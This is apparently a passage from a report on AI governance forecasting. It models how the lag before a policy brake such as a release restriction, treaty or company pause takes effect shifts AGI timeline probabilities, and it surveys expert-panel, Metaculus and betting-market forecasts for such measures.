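Most of the disagreement about timelines concerns the next few years, so it matters whether brakes are especially likely to delay AGI that would otherwise arrive then. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2, 4, 8 or 16 years without a brake, each with a probability of 25%. Let the yearly hazard of a brake be 1.5 times the square of the speed of progress, as in the earlier speed-based example. The table shows how much probability stays on each date. The rest moves to later dates, and how much later depends on how long the brake lasts.

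| AGI without a brake | Before allowing for brakes | No lag | 18-month lag | 3-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | 25% | 12% | 21% | 25% |
| In 4 years | 25% | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| In 8 years | 25% | 21% | 21% | 22% |
| In 16 years | 25% | 23% | 23% | 23% |

A brake that works immediately removes more than half of the probability on the earliest date. With an 18-month lag, most of that probability remains, and with a three-year lag, all of it does, even though society reacts just as strongly.

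A forecaster might therefore lower the probability of AGI in 2028 to account for a possible executive order or joint pause by the leading companies, because either could take effect within weeks. A law that takes three years to work is no reason to lower it.

### What forecasters expect

The best recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, also gave 50% by 2030.

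Forecasters who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that AI was already dangerous enough to restrict. They also pointed to the European Union's new powers from August. Those who expected a late restriction thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate the use of a technology rather than its release.

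Two days after the survey closed, the American government issued its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not count for the survey's question because Anthropic had already released both models. But by December, Hashim and colleagues thought the administration was in effect already approving advanced models before release, so the forecast of 50% by 2030 may now be too low.

The experts seem to expect most release restrictions to come before any AI catastrophe. They gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 and, if it did, a 25% chance that the event would happen by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, far below the chance of a release restriction by 2030.

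The panel's dates do not suggest that the yearly chance of a restriction keeps rising. Going from 25% in 2028 to 50% in 2030 implies a chance of about 18% a year if no restriction has happened yet, and going from 50% to 75% over the next four years implies about 16%. This is only weak evidence against brakes becoming likelier as AGI nears, because the panel forecast calendar years rather than levels of capability. A restriction on release may also do little to slow development inside a company.

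Metaculus has questions on stronger measures, most of them about treaties. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) opened on 12 March 2024 and covers treaties that control or monitor AI development. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* covers only whether the two countries will sign one. Later values for both appear in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, which also has a question about the response to a disaster. *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) is about pausing large training runs.

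| Event | Date of forecast | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds | May–June 2026 | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 | LEAP experts |
| US and China sign an AGI-limiting treaty before 2030 | June 2026 | 5% | Metaculus |
| US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | July 2025 | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 | Metaculus |
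| The same | October 2025 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | Metaculus |
| US and China sign such a treaty | January 2025 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 | Metaculus |
| The same | October 2025 | 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035, 50% by 2040 | Metaculus |
| One of the three companies pauses all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026 | June 2025 | 2.5% | Metaculus |
| Policy response is insufficient, if AI kills over 1 million people before 2050 | October 2025 | 78% | Metaculus |

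The forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Forecasters thought a treaty to monitor AI was several times more likely than one to limit AGI, though the forecasts date from different months. Only a treaty limiting AGI would clearly be a policy brake. The 78% figure suggests that even a catastrophe would not guarantee an adequate response, but only a few dozen people answered that question.

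Both forecasts for the broader treaty fell during 2025, although AI improved that year. This is at most weak evidence against the idea that brakes strengthen with capability, because forecasters may have already allowed for the improvement, and about 20 answers to each question are too few to show a reliable trend.

The October figures for signing a treaty imply a 26% chance in the roughly four years to 2030. If none is signed by then, the chance is 19% over the next five years, and if there is still none, 17% over the five after that. These figures suggest that forecasters expect the chance to fall over time, but disagreement among them could produce the same pattern. If some expect a treaty soon and others expect none at all, the chance implied by the group's combined forecast falls over time even though no individual thinks it will.

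AGI could arrive during these years. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The LEAP experts see an even chance of a release restriction by about the same time. A treaty limiting AGI before 2030 looks very unlikely.

Forecasts of company pauses have changed more. The 2.5% figure was for a pause in all large training runs, so the brief, partial pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 would not have counted. By 10 October, traders on the betting site Polymarket put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training before the end of that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The two questions differ too much to show how large the change was, and a company's own pause is a policy brake only if political pressure causes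 it.

None of these forecasts gives separate chances of a brake under fast and slow progress, but LEAP made that comparison for catastrophes. The median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Some forecasters who thought such a death toll unlikely expected earlier accidents to lead to protective rules. Asking the same panel to forecast release restrictions under both scenarios would show whether experts expect a stronger response when AI advances faster.
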